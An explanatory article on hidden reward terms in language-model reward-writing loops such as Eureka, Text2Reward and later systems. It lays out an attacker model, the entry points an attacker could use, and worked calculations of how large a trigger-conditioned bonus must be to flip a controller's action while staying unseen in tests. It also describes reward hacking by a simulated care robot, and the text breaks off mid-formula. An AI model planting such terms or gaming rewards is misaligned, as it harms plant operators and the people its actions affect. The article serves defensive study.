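# Hidden reward terms in language-model reward-writing loops such as Eureka and Text2Reward

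## What is a reward-writing loop, and what is a hidden reward term?

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. A program called the reward code scores what the controller does, and over many attempts the controller learns to do whatever scores well. For most of the field's history, people wrote this code by hand. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) and *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) use a language model to write it instead. Both are reward-writing loops, in which the model writes reward code for a robot, a learning algorithm trains a controller on that code, and the model uses the results to revise the code.

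Reward code shapes what the trained controller will do, so anyone who can influence the code has some control over the machine. A hidden reward term is a part of the reward code that the people responsible for the system don't know about and that serves someone else's aim. A term that takes effect only in certain situations is especially worrying, because the controller could behave normally in every test that doesn't include those situations.

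### A cooling plant as the learner

A large building's chiller plant cools the water that cools the building's air. Hand-written rules usually determine how many chillers to run, how cold to make the water and how fast to pump it. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) used a learned controller to make these decisions at two sites, a university campus and a commercial building with shops, flats and a clinic.

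The *state* is what the controller can observe, here 50 numbers such as temperatures, water flow and which machines are on, refreshed every five minutes. The *action* is what it can set, here a list of 12 target values and on/off switches. The *reward* is a single number for each step. Luo and colleagues used minus the energy the plant consumed in those five minutes, so less energy means more reward. Training produces the *policy*, the rule that maps states to actions.

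Because an action now can cost or save energy later, the policy learns to maximise a sum over time, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and not just the next reward. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. With γ = 0.99 and five-minute steps, a unit of energy saved in an hour's time is worth about 0.89 of a unit saved now, and one saved this time tomorrow about a twentieth. (Luo and colleagues in fact dropped the discount and added up energy over a fixed window, which facility managers found easier to follow.)

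Their controller used 9% less energy than the rule-based one at one site and 13% less at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes these as two live field experiments, not a broad rollout. It also notes that the controller only recommended settings and returned control to the ordinary rules when it had no safe action.

Most reinforcement learning happens in a *simulator*, a program that imitates the plant or robot so that a half-trained policy can make mistakes without damaging anything. Luo and colleagues had no simulator good enough, and they got about 300 data points a day from the real plant. That is too little data for a reward-writing loop, which trains a new policy for every reward it tries. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark covering 14 published methods, gives a sample budget of five rounds, with ten candidate rewards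 per round and a million training steps for each candidate. Those 50 million steps would take about 475 years on a real chiller plant at one step every five minutes.

In *DCoPilot*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked around this for data-centre cooling by building a simulator from operating data. GPT-3.5-Turbo then wrote five candidate rewards in each of five rounds, and the reward-writing phase took about 21 minutes on one server. So far, the loop has been used on cooling plants only in simulation.

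### Why the job went to language models

Saving energy seems easier to reward than everything else the building's owners care about. Luo and colleagues had 59 constraints on the controller's actions and 24 on its readings, and they kept these out of the reward because they found it "very hard to elicit specific penalty values" for breaking one. Most designers put such requirements into the reward and adjust the weights until the policy looks right. Ma and colleagues cite a survey in which 92% of reinforcement-learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% called the results sub-optimal. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) similarly reports that all eight research teams who described how they arrived at their driving rewards had tuned them by hand.

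Designing a reward is hard partly because the reward that best matches the task is often useless for learning. A robot that scores a point only for finishing the task may never earn it. Designers therefore add rewards for intermediate steps, such as moving the gripper closer to the cube, and they can get each of these wrong. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) described another problem in *Inverse Reward Design*. A designer writes a reward with particular training scenarios in mind, and it may produce quite different behavior in a scenario the designer never considered.

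Writing reward functions involves a lot of repetitive programming, which suits a language model well. In Ma and colleagues' tests on 29 simulated robot tasks, model-written rewards beat expert-written ones on 83% of the tasks.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* divides the loop into five stages. First, a language model proposes candidate rewards from a description of the task and information about the environment, often its source code. Second, some systems screen the candidates for coding errors or obvious faults. Third, a learning algorithm trains a policy on each remaining candidate. Fourth, the system evaluates the policies. Fifth, it selects one or more rewards to carry into the next round, along with feedback on how training went. Many systems select using a fitness function F, a score separate from the reward that measures how well the policy does the task. For a cube-lifting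 robot, F might be the share of attempts that end with the cube held in place, so eight successes in ten attempts give F = 0.8. The loop searches for the reward R that maximises the expected value of F(A(R)), where A(R) is the policy trained on R.

F measures only behaviour in the situations the evaluation includes, not the reward code. A reward term that doesn't change behaviour in those situations therefore doesn't change F.

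### What makes a term hidden

Write R(s, a) for the reward the plant's engineers want for taking action a in state s. Someone who wants different behaviour on certain occasions could add a second piece:

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + B(s, a), where B(s, a) = 0 unless s meets some condition C.

B is a state-conditioned bonus (or a penalty, if negative). If the policy learns from B as its author hopes, it does what the engineers want outside C and what someone else wants inside C. Security researchers call planted behaviour of this kind a backdoor, and the condition that sets it off a trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes one of the simplest examples, which researchers built by hand for study. An agent crosses a small grid to a goal square, past a line of lava with one gap. It earns reward for reaching the goal when the trigger is absent and for stepping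 into the lava when the trigger is present.

A condition alone doesn't prove that a reward has a hidden term, though, because honest rewards often contain conditions. A robot arm's reward may include a penalty that applies only when a joint is near its limit. The chiller-plant reward in *Optimizing Industrial HVAC Systems with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2022) includes a fixed penalty that applies or not depending on how many chillers are running. In *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025), the controller receives a large negative reward until it has met every hard constraint, and only then can it earn a positive reward.

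Some reward terms are simply mistakes. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) gives the example of a language model that rewards a pot's speed while a robot lifts it, although that speed only accompanies success and does not cause it. Ma and colleagues' showcase example, a reward for turning an object in a robot hand, seems to contain a subtler mistake. One line penalises spin above a threshold of 0.5. One would expect the penalty to grow with speed, but as printed it is largest just past the threshold and shrinks as the spin gets faster, with less than 1% of it left at a speed of 1.5. There is no reason to suspect malice, but a reader who had only the code could not rule it out.

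Reward hacking also differs from a hidden reward term, because the policy finds a flaw that nobody planted. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) defines it as maximising the measured reward through unintended means. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a simulated care robot that learned to scratch a patient's itch and scored at least 75% on the benchmark's own reward, while at one point pressing on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The outcome can be as bad as anything an attacker would want, but without an attacker there is no reason for the bad behaviour to be delayed until a moment that someone chose.

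Two lines of toy pseudocode show how little the form of a term gives away:

```
if outdoor_temp > 35:   reward += 0.1 * pump_speed
if day == "Tuesday":    reward += 0.1 * pump_speed
```

Suppose the plant's engineers asked for the first line, to keep more water moving in hot weather, and wrote the request into the specification. The second line came from a firm that sells replacement pumps, and nobody at the plant knows it is there. The Tuesday line looks odder, but oddness doesn't show whether a line is a hidden term. If the pump firm had planted the hot-weather line, the same code would be a hidden term, and the Tuesday line might be there because the plant flushes its pipes that day. Real plants have stranger rules than either of these. One of Luo and colleagues' honest constraints capped a temperature by a formula with two minimums and a maximum nested inside one another, using values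 the facility manager could change.

Whether a reward term is hidden depends on its purpose and on whether anyone disclosed it to the people responsible. A reviewer who finds every condition in the code may still need an independent record of what the owners asked for.

### The attacker

*Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who build reinforcement-learning systems take code, trained models and components from public repositories and change as little as possible, since even small edits can ruin performance. A pseudonymous contributor, a third-party developer or the operator of a hosted training service could therefore plant a hidden reward term. In a reward-writing loop, the suppliers of language models and example libraries could also do so, as could an insider or commercial rival with access to any of these.

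Attackers also differ in what they know. In *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*, Huang, V B and colleagues (2026) use the standard terms: white-box attackers know the whole system, grey-box attackers know part of it, such as which language model it uses, and black-box attackers know only what an outside user can see. An insider might have white-box knowledge. Someone who posts a doctored example to a public library more likely has grey-box knowledge and has to guess the task and the simulator.

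The attacker considered here can reach at least one of four things:

- the prompt, meaning the task description and the account of the environment that the model reads;
- retrieved text, such as the library of past instructions and reward code from which Xie and colleagues' system picks an example to show the model;
- the language model itself;
- the feedback that goes back to the model after training, whether statistics or a person's comments.

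The attacker cannot change the simulator, the learning algorithm or the policy's weights. This restriction matters because attacks through those routes already exist and need no hidden reward term. Vyas and colleagues built two attacks, one of which directly edits the weights of a finished policy. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) studies the reverse case, an attacker who cannot alter rewards and works through the simulator. Loops often paste the simulator's source code into the prompt, and the attacker considered here can tamper with the copy the language model reads but not with the program that runs.

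The attacker wants the policy to show the chosen behaviour when the trigger is present and to do its proper job the rest of the time. The attack success rate measures how often the behaviour occurs when the trigger is present. *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, like much earlier work, treats an attack as stealthy if the tampered policy performs about as well as a clean one trained by the same algorithm. In a reward-writing loop, stealth also helps the hidden term survive selection, because a reward whose hidden term lowers F will probably lose to another candidate and be discarded. Since the attacker has no access to the finished controller, the trigger must be something that occurs in the plant's normal operation, such as hot weather, or that the attacker can cause from outside.

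### Has anyone done it?

No one appears to have publicly demonstrated a hidden-reward-term attack from end to end. Such a demonstration would start at one of the four entry points, get a language model to write the hidden term, carry that term through selection and training, and show the backdoor working in the resulting policy. In early December 2026, seven searches of the preprint server arXiv and one general web search found no such attack on any reward-writing loop. The searches did not cover news reports, and a company that had found such an attack in its own pipeline might well keep it private.

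The closest published studies each cover only part of the chain. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in RL*, planted backdoors in simulated walking robots by altering only the rewards, using unusual body positions as triggers. Their attack involved no language model, and it changed the stored reward numbers during training, not the code that computes them. *Bait* (2026) shows that a harmful reward function can undo the safety training of a language-model agent, but the attacker supplies that function. Xie and Wei-Kocsis (2026), in *From Prompt to Physical Action*, put backdoors into the small add-on weights that adapt a language model to a task, but their model turned a user's requests into robot commands and wrote no rewards.

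Some of the evidence therefore concerns whether outsiders can make a language model write what they want, and the rest concerns whether a policy will learn a backdoor from a tampered reward. An attack on a reward-writing loop needs both to happen, with the loop's own selection step in between. For now, any estimate of how often such an attack would work must be inferred from systems that only partly resemble the loop.

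## How do Eureka, Text2Reward and later systems write rewards?

Eureka writes many candidate rewards and keeps the one whose policy scores best on the fitness function F, with no person involved. Text2Reward works on one reward at a time and asks a person who has watched the trained robot what to change. Most later systems build on Eureka.

### Eureka's algorithm

Eureka needs a task description, the simulator's source code, a language model and F. The description can be a single sentence, such as "To make the humanoid run as fast as possible". F comes with the benchmark task and is usually one line of code. For the running humanoid it is the distance gained since the previous step, and for a cart balancing a pole it is how long the pole stays up. The procedure itself is short:

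```
repeat 5 times:
    ask the model for 16 reward functions
    train a policy on each one and score it with F
    next prompt  = this round's best reward + its reward reflection
    final answer = best reward from any round so far
```

Eureka's first prompt addresses the model as a reward engineer and asks for a Python function that computes the reward. A script cuts the simulator's source code down to the part that produces the robot's observations, leaving out any existing reward code. This saves money, keeps the prompt short enough for the model to read, and hides the simulator's inner workings. The model's function may use only variables that the environment defines, which limits what a hidden reward term could respond to. For example, a term that applies on Tuesdays in a cooling plant would need a simulator that tracks the day.

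The function must return the total reward and a list of named reward components. In the showcase example from Ma and colleagues' paper, the total is 0.5 times a rotation reward, plus 0.3 times a distance reward, minus 0.2 times a spin penalty. The list holds the three values before weighting, so a reader has to look up a component's weight in the code to know how much it contributed to the total.

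The model answers the same prompt 16 times independently. Some of these first attempts crash, but at least one of the 16 ran in every environment Ma and colleagues tried. If half of all candidates crashed, the chance of all 16 crashing would be one in 65,536.

Eureka then trains one policy on each working candidate, using PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, with the benchmark's own settings. It scores each policy with F and picks the candidate with the highest score. For that candidate, it writes a reward reflection, which lists the values of each component and of F at regular points during training, along with their maximum, mean and minimum. The next prompt contains the winning code, the reflection and three tips. The model should rewrite the whole reward if the success rate stays near zero; rescale, rewrite or drop any component that hardly changes during training; and scale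 down any component that is much larger than the rest.

Older rewards and reflections then disappear from the prompt, but Eureka separately keeps the highest-scoring reward from any round. Suppose the best reward in round two scores 0.6 and the best in round three scores 0.5. In round four the model revises the 0.5 reward and no longer sees the 0.6 one, but Eureka still returns the 0.6 reward at the end unless a later one scores higher. A hidden reward term in the 0.6 reward could therefore be missing from the prompt and still shape the finished controller.

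Ma and colleagues ran the five rounds five times from scratch for each task, for a total of up to 400 candidate rewards, and then trained five new policies on the final reward. One run took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 GPUs.

F determines which reward is selected, and it can be much narrower than the task. In one task, two robot hands must pour water from a kettle into a bucket. An attempt counts as a success under F if the spout is within 0.05 length units of the bucket, whether or not any water comes out. Two rewards could train the hands to use the kettle quite differently and get the same score, as long as both bring the spout to the bucket.

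### Eureka's results in 2023

The 83% figure slightly overstates how often Eureka's rewards beat expert-written ones, because it seems to include ties. Ma and colleagues used GPT-4 and tested ten kinds of robot, and the benchmarks' designers wrote the expert rewards. In their breakdown, Eureka matched or beat the experts on all nine tasks of one benchmark and on 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks in the other, which is 24 of 29 tasks, or 83%. The average improvement was 52%, with each task's score capped so that a few very large gains would not dominate.

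Eureka produced better rewards from two rounds of 16 candidates than from 32 first attempts, so the gain from revision did not come only from having more candidates. It performed worse with the weaker GPT-3.5 but still matched or exceeded the experts on most of the nine tasks.

Ma and colleagues also measured how closely Eureka's rewards correlated with the expert ones. Most correlated only weakly, and the correlation was weaker on harder tasks. A few were negatively correlated with the expert reward and still produced much better policies. A reviewer who tried to spot tampered rewards by comparing them with what an expert would write would therefore get many false alarms.

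Eureka can also start from a human-written reward, or take comments from a person in place of the reflection. In the second case, the person's judgement replaces F and Eureka writes one candidate per round. Ma and colleagues used this to teach the humanoid a more natural run. A large majority of 20 students preferred this run to the automatic version's, although it was a bit slower.

### Text2Reward

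Text2Reward gives the model an expert-written summary of the environment, whereas Eureka gives it source code. The summary looks like Python code and lists the robot, the objects and their properties, with types and comments. The prompt also contains the instruction, descriptions of useful functions, such as those that compute distances between points or handle rotations, and, optionally, one similar task with its reward code from a library. The instruction can come from the user or from a language model that has broken a longer job into steps.

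Text2Reward runs the new code and returns any error message to the model until the code works. Xie and colleagues report that this reduced the error rate from 10% to nearly zero. A learning algorithm then trains a policy on the reward.

Where Eureka would compute F, Text2Reward shows the user videos of the trained policy, and the user comments in ordinary language. In one case, the instruction to make a four-legged robot lie down did not specify which side should face up. The user clarified this, and the model rewrote the reward accordingly.

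In Xie and colleagues' feedback experiments, the person commenting could see the videos and the learning curve but no code. People who can't program can therefore use the method, but they can object only to behaviour they see, and they may never see the effects of a reward term that applies only in rare conditions.

Xie and colleagues tested 17 manipulation tasks, such as picking up a cube or opening a drawer. On 13 of them, policies trained on the model's rewards learned about as fast and as well as those trained on expert rewards, or better. Xie and colleagues report that the model's rewards did better on four tasks, presumably among these 13. The robots also learned six new movements, including a front flip, with success rates between 94% and 100%. No expert rewards existed for these movements, so Xie and colleagues judged success themselves from 100 attempts at each.

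Feedback helped most on a cube-stacking task. When the first prompt included an example from the library, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to almost 100%. Without the example, the first reward was worse and the comments helped less.

### Longer memories

Eureka discards old rewards whether they were good or bad, so if one round goes badly, the next starts from a worse reward. Several systems from 2026 try to fix this by giving the model more of the history.

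Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, arrange the rewards in a tree. Each node holds the reward code, the model's design idea in words, the F score and the training feedback. To decide which reward to develop next, RF-Agent starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the child with the highest value of

(Q − Q_min) / (Q_max − Q_min) + λ · ( √(2 log(N_parent + 1) / N_child) + σ(v) ).

Q reflects the best scores found at or below the node, so the first term favours rewards that scored well or led to others that did. N counts visits, so the square root favours branches that the search has visited less. The last term uses v, the model's own estimate of how likely the reward is to produce an expert-level policy, and σ puts v on a common scale. The weight λ shrinks as the search goes on, so early in the search both F and the model's estimates of its own rewards help determine which rewards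 survive.

After choosing a reward, RF-Agent gives the model one of five kinds of instruction: change the reward's structure, change its weights, combine it with other high-scoring rewards, draw lessons from the series of revisions that led to it, or write something different from what is already in the tree.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*, keep individual pieces of reward code, which they call modules. The model first writes four to six of them, each for one aspect of the task. It can later add, delete, modify or rewrite modules, and each reward is a weighted sum of at most five:

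R(s, a) = w₁m₁(s, a) + w₂m₂(s, a) + …

Half of each weight comes from the model's judgement. The other half depends on how closely the module's reward rose and fell with task performance during training. So a module can keep considerable weight without contributing anything. For example, the model might rate five modules equally when four have a correlation of 0.8 with performance and the fifth has none. With the settings Liu and colleagues used, the fifth ends up with almost half as much weight as each of the others once the running averages settle.

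MLREF trains three versions of the module collection in each round. It discards any version that scores more than 0.1 below the best result so far and pools the modules from the rest. If no version qualifies, it goes back to the previous collection. A hidden reward term can pass this test more easily than Eureka's, where a term reaches the next prompt only if the whole reward beats 15 others. In MLREF, the term can join the collection as part of any version that scores within 0.1 of the best result.

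*R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the five best rewards found so far and gives the model three roles. The Explorer looks for unusual designs, the Guardian makes careful improvements to the best reward, and the Evolver combines two good rewards. The first round uses no roles. The Explorer then writes 12 of the 16 candidates, but by the fifth round it writes none and the other two roles write eight each. All three roles see the best reward so far in their prompts, so a hidden term in that reward would appear in the prompt for every new candidate until a better reward replaced it.

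*Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Mo, 2026) also reuses parts of rewards. Its system compares components by text and apparent meaning, reuses those that match, and focuses on revising those that resemble no others. It then tunes the numbers in each component separately. The system would therefore give less attention to a hidden term that looked like familiar reward code than to an unusual but legitimate one.

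### How much better than Eureka?

The first three systems have higher reported average scores than Eureka on a shared set of simulated tasks, with about 80 training runs each. In the scores below, 0 means no better than training directly on F, and 1 means as good as the expert's reward. The last two columns are recalculated from each paper's results for the individual tasks, leaving out one task because it affects the averages so strongly.

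| Later system and language model | Eureka, all tasks | Later system, all tasks | Eureka, without the cabinet task | Later system, without the cabinet task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RF-Agent, GPT-4o-mini | 0.63 | 1.70 | 0.83 | 1.25 |
| RF-Agent, GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.68 | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| MLREF, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.14 | 3.29 | 1.64 | 1.56 |
| R2E, Qwen3-Max | 1.46 | 2.49 | 1.13 | 1.36 |

In the cabinet task, a robot arm trained with the expert's reward opens the cabinet only about 11% or 12% of the time. Scores are relative to the expert's, so a policy that always succeeds gets 8 or even 14, while scores on the other tasks rarely exceed 2.5. Without this task, R2E and RF-Agent with GPT-4o lose most of their advantage over Eureka, and MLREF falls slightly behind it.

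Liu and colleagues also tested ten two-handed tasks. MLREF had the highest average success rate, 71% against Eureka's 66%, but came first on only two of the ten. Across all 17 tasks, Eureka came first on eight, MLREF on six and RF-Agent on three. Some of these differences may be luck, because policies trained on the same reward can score very differently. When Liu and colleagues trained five policies on MLREF's final reward for one robot-hand task, the scores averaged 11.75 with a standard deviation of 9.69.

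That much variation also affects selection, because Eureka trains each candidate only once before ranking it. A reward whose hidden term slightly harms performance could still rank first in its round by chance.

The choice of language model can matter more than the search method. In Gao and colleagues' figures for the six tasks other than the cabinet, switching from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-4o improves Eureka's score by 0.36. With GPT-4o, replacing Eureka with RF-Agent adds only 0.15. Eureka's basic design has therefore held up well, and findings about how it treats a hidden term should be informative about its successors. They are least informative about how long a term would last, because the successors retain more information.

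### A 2026 rerun with GPT-6 Astra

In *Agentic Robot Creation Through Generation, Verification, and Revision*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) reran a Eureka-style loop in October 2026 as a baseline for their system, RoboForge. They used GPT-6 Astra, a far more capable model than the original GPT-4. RoboForge first designs a reference motion for the robot to imitate, then revises the motion, the reward or both after watching the trained policy.

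The tasks were 19 movements for four robots, such as a sad walk for a robot ostrich and a handstand for a robot gorilla. Fifty-seven people rated the motions from 1 to 5. The Eureka-style loop averaged 2.10 and RoboForge averaged 3.97. A version of RoboForge that never revised its first motion scored 3.60.

Li and colleagues tested a much smaller Eureka-style loop than the original, so these ratings don't show that Eureka has become obsolete. To keep the amount of training equal, they gave the loop two rounds of two candidates instead of the original's five rounds of 16. Many of the tasks also depend on style, which is hard to express in a reward without a motion to copy. When Li and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra choose its own method, it added reference motions in 16 of the 19 tasks and averaged 3.61.

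For hidden reward terms, the more important difference between the rerun and the original is where the evaluator came from. Ma and colleagues took F from existing benchmarks, so the model that wrote the rewards did not influence how Eureka scored them. In the rerun, GPT-6 Astra built the evaluator before the search began, wrote the rewards, compared the resulting policies and chose the winner. Li and colleagues kept the evaluator unchanged once the search started and added no selection rule of their own. New tasks often come without a ready-made F, so other users may well have the model build one too, and F would then no longer be an independent check on the model.

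### From simulation to real machines

Almost all the results so far come from simulated robots, but some policies have been run on real ones. Xie and colleagues trained a robot arm in simulation to pick up a cube and to stack one cube on another, then ran the policies on a real Franka Panda arm, using a depth camera and an image-recognition model to locate the cubes. Li and colleagues 3D-printed their gorilla, a small robot with eight motors, and used RoboForge's policies to make it walk and wave. They did not report running the Eureka-style policies on it. Chang and colleagues cite DrEureka (2024), a follow-up by several of Eureka's authors on transferring policies from simulation to reality.

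The arm and the gorilla were laboratory demonstrations. Both were trained in simulation, and only the finished policy went onto the robot. A policy is a large set of numbers that works without the reward code used to train it, so someone who receives such a robot and wants to look for a hidden reward term would have to get the reward code from whoever trained the policy.

There is less evidence from infrastructure. The DCoPilot study ran a reward-writing loop for data-centre cooling, but only in simulation. *AutoB2G* (Zhang, Sethuvenkatraman and colleagues, 2026) applies language models to controlling buildings that share an electricity grid, also in simulation. A user describes a study in ordinary language, and the model picks the pieces it needs from a library of simulation code, assembles them into a program, runs it and repairs what fails. The settings include the controller and its reward.

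AutoB2G shows how a reward term can help one party while harming another, although it is not a reward-writing loop, because its repairs fix faults in the program and do not revise the reward based on how well the policy did. Zhang and colleagues simulated eight buildings and trained controllers with and without reward terms for grid health. With one learning algorithm, the grid terms cut the share of voltage readings outside the permitted range from 6.6% to 2.1%. The buildings also got colder, with the average deviation on the cold side rising from 3.1 to 4.7 °C. The grid terms were not hidden, but someone who saw only the voltage figures would still have missed their effect on the occupants.

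For traffic, Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 journal article on using a language model to design rewards for vehicles that drive in platoons. Neither that citation nor the systems above show whether operators use reward-writing loops for traffic signals or chemical plants, and companies could be doing so without publishing it. In published work, reward-writing loops have produced policies for a few real robots in laboratories, while their use in building control has stayed in simulation.

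### What the model reads

How much an attacker gains from tampered text depends partly on how long it stays in the model's context. In Eureka, altered simulator code would appear in the prompt for all 80 candidates in a run, while a hidden term in one candidate's code reaches the next prompt only if that candidate is selected as the best in its round.

| What enters the context | System | Who supplies it | Does it persist between iterations? |
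|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions and tips for writing rewards | All | The system's developers | Yes |
| Task description | All | The user or the benchmark's designers; in Text2Reward, sometimes a language model | Yes |
| Simulator code, usually trimmed | Eureka, RF-Agent, MLREF, R2E | The simulator's developers; in Eureka, a script trims it | Yes |
| Summary of the environment and list of helper functions | Text2Reward | An expert | Yes |
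| One example of a task and its reward code (optional) | Text2Reward | Experts at first, later also the model | The library persists from task to task |
| Error messages | Text2Reward, RF-Agent, MLREF | The software that runs the code | Until the model has fixed the error; in MLREF, they inform the next round |
| Code of the last round's best reward | Eureka | The model, or a person who supplies the starting reward | For one round |
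| Component values and F during training | Eureka | The training software, with F from the benchmark's designers | For one round |
| Comments on the robot's behaviour | Text2Reward, Eureka's human-feedback version | The user | In later prompts in Text2Reward; for one round in Eureka |
| Earlier rewards with design ideas, F scores and training feedback | RF-Agent | The model and the training software | Yes, in the tree; each prompt shows a selection |
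| Modules, revision plans, training results and the model's reflections on them | MLREF | The model and the training software | Modules stay until the model deletes them or a rollback removes them; results come from the best and latest rounds |
| Instructions for the three roles | R2E | The system's developers | Yes, from the second round |
| The best rewards so far and their scores | R2E | The model and the training software | Until better rewards displace them |
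| Component values and the evaluator's feedback | GPT-6 Astra rerun of Eureka | The training software, with an evaluator that the model built | From the first round to the second, which is the last |

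## When does an extra reward term change behaviour?

A hidden reward term does harm only if it changes how the trained policy acts. Many added terms don't, because earning the bonus would reduce the policy's other rewards by more than the bonus adds.

### When the best action flips

As before, the trained reward is the engineers' reward R plus a bonus B that is zero unless a condition C holds. The usual measure of an action is its Q-value. This is the reward for taking action a in state s, plus the discounted value of what follows if the policy acts as well as possible from then on:

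Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[V(next state)].

V is the value of a state under the best policy, and E averages over the states that might come next. Let a* be the best action in s under R alone, and let w be the action the attacker wants. Taking w instead of a* loses

L = [R(s, a*) − R(s, w)] + γ · (E[V after a*] − E[V after w]).

The part in square brackets is the immediate loss and the rest is the discounted future loss. If B adds a bonus b to action w in state s, the best action changes from a* to w when b > L.

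This assumes that the choice doesn't affect how often the policy can collect the bonus later. If C depends on the weather, later bonuses add the same amount to both sides and cancel. If taking w makes C more likely to hold again, the extra bonuses favour w, so a smaller b is enough.

### The cooling plant, with numbers

Suppose a flag that the controller can't influence appears in the plant's data on 0.5% of steps, or about 44 hours a year. The attacker wants the controller to start an unneeded chiller when the flag is present. Doing so loses 1 unit of reward immediately and leaves the plant in a state worth 4 units less, perhaps because a chiller must run for some time once started. With a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold is 1 + 0.99 × 4 = 4.96.

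With a bonus of 3, leaving the chiller off still yields 1.96 more reward than starting it, so a fully trained policy never collects the bonus. With a bonus of 6, starting the chiller yields 1.04 more, and the policy learns to start it whenever the flag is present.

The bonus of 6 barely changes the averages. It adds 0.005 × 6 = 0.03 to the mean reward per step. If the plant normally earns 1 unit per step, running the unneeded chiller lowers task performance by about 0.005 × 4.96 ≈ 0.025 per step, or 2.5%, in tests that include the flag at its usual rate. Tests without the flag show no loss. The total training reward, which includes the bonus, rises by about 0.5%.

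Whether a test includes the flag depends on how the flagged hours are spread over time. If they were scattered at random, a test of 1,000 steps would miss them all less than 1% of the time. If all 44 hours fall in a single heatwave, a test on a week in April would include none of them.

The attacker needs a bonus above 4.96 to change behaviour, however often the flag appears. If the flag appeared half as often, the loss and the effect on the averages would both halve.

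### Bonuses for being somewhere

The chiller bonus depends on the action, whereas a bonus for being in a state adds the same amount to every action available there. The state bonus makes that state more valuable, so the policy becomes more likely to choose actions that lead to the state or stay in it.

Parr's lecture slides *Shaping* (2024) describe a robot footballer that receives a small reward for getting the ball. The robot can end up "vibrating" against the ball, touching it repeatedly and never trying to score.

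Even a very small state bonus can have this effect, because the policy can collect it on every step. A bonus of 0.05 per step for keeping the water unusually cold is worth up to 0.05 / (1 − 0.99) = 5 if the policy holds the water there indefinitely. The bonus in the chiller example was more than 100 times as large but worth slightly less, at 4.96. However, the policy would then overcool the water during ordinary operation, when the plant's staff could notice.

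A bonus for being in a certain state doesn't change behaviour if the policy has no influence over that state. A reward for hot weather, for example, adds the same amount whatever the controller does. To change behaviour only during hot weather, the term has to depend on what the controller does when it is hot, as the hot-weather pump line in the earlier toy code does.

An action bonus can also encourage the policy to seek out the condition that triggers the bonus. In the chiller example, a bonus of 6 makes each flagged step worth 1.04 more than before. If the controller could cause the flag, it might learn to do so, and the odd behaviour would then appear in situations that the attacker wanted to look normal.

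### Terms that provably change nothing

Adding extra rewards to speed up learning is known as reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of extra reward that never changes which policies are best. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a function that gives every state a number, and adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for each move from state s to state s′. (This F is the usual symbol for a shaping term and has nothing to do with the fitness function.)

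The proof is short. Over T steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

γ[Φ(s₁)] − Φ(s₀) + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

because each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If training episodes go on indefinitely, γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the first term on the right shrinks to zero. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state, and the policy has no control over that. Every policy's total therefore shifts by the same amount. When episodes can end, as when a robot falls over, Φ also has to be zero in the final state.

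Klassen (2016), in a lecture also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, shows what goes wrong without a potential. A bicycle loses 1 point per move and gets 100 at the goal. To help it learn, the designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal. One move forward and one back now earn 2 − 1 = 1 point, so with no discounting the bicycle can earn more by circling forever than by reaching the goal. This happened in a more complicated simulation in 1998, where the learner drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. A potential that rises by 3 with each move towards the goal fixes the problem, because the bicycle then loses an extra 3 points for each move away and the extra points cancel over a round trip.

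A hidden bonus like the one in the chiller example is not potential-based. The policy receives 6 when the flag is present, and no later step subtracts it. The bonus can also differ between two actions taken in the same state that lead to the same next state, whereas a potential-based term depends only on the states before and after the move.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of robot locomotion, similarly distinguishes direct rewards for the current level of a quantity from potential-based rewards for improving it. Many legitimate reward terms are direct rewards, so a term that fails the potential-based test isn't necessarily malicious.

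Potential-based terms can still affect training. Parr points out that a badly chosen potential can slow learning and waste exploration. A loop that stops every candidate after a fixed number of steps might therefore produce a worse policy, even though the optimal policy is the same.

### Harmless in one plant, harmful in another

Ng and colleagues also proved that any added term that is not potential-based can change the best policy in some environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) strengthened this result. Even if the designer knows that certain moves between states are impossible, only potential-based terms are guaranteed to preserve the best policy, as long as the environment could let the agent choose between the remaining moves.

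The bonus of 3 isn't potential-based either, yet it did no harm. There is no contradiction, because Ng and colleagues asked which terms are safe in every environment and the chiller example has only one. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which changes are safe when the environment is fixed. A new reward R′ keeps the same best actions if some function Ψ, which gives every state a number, satisfies

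E[R′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

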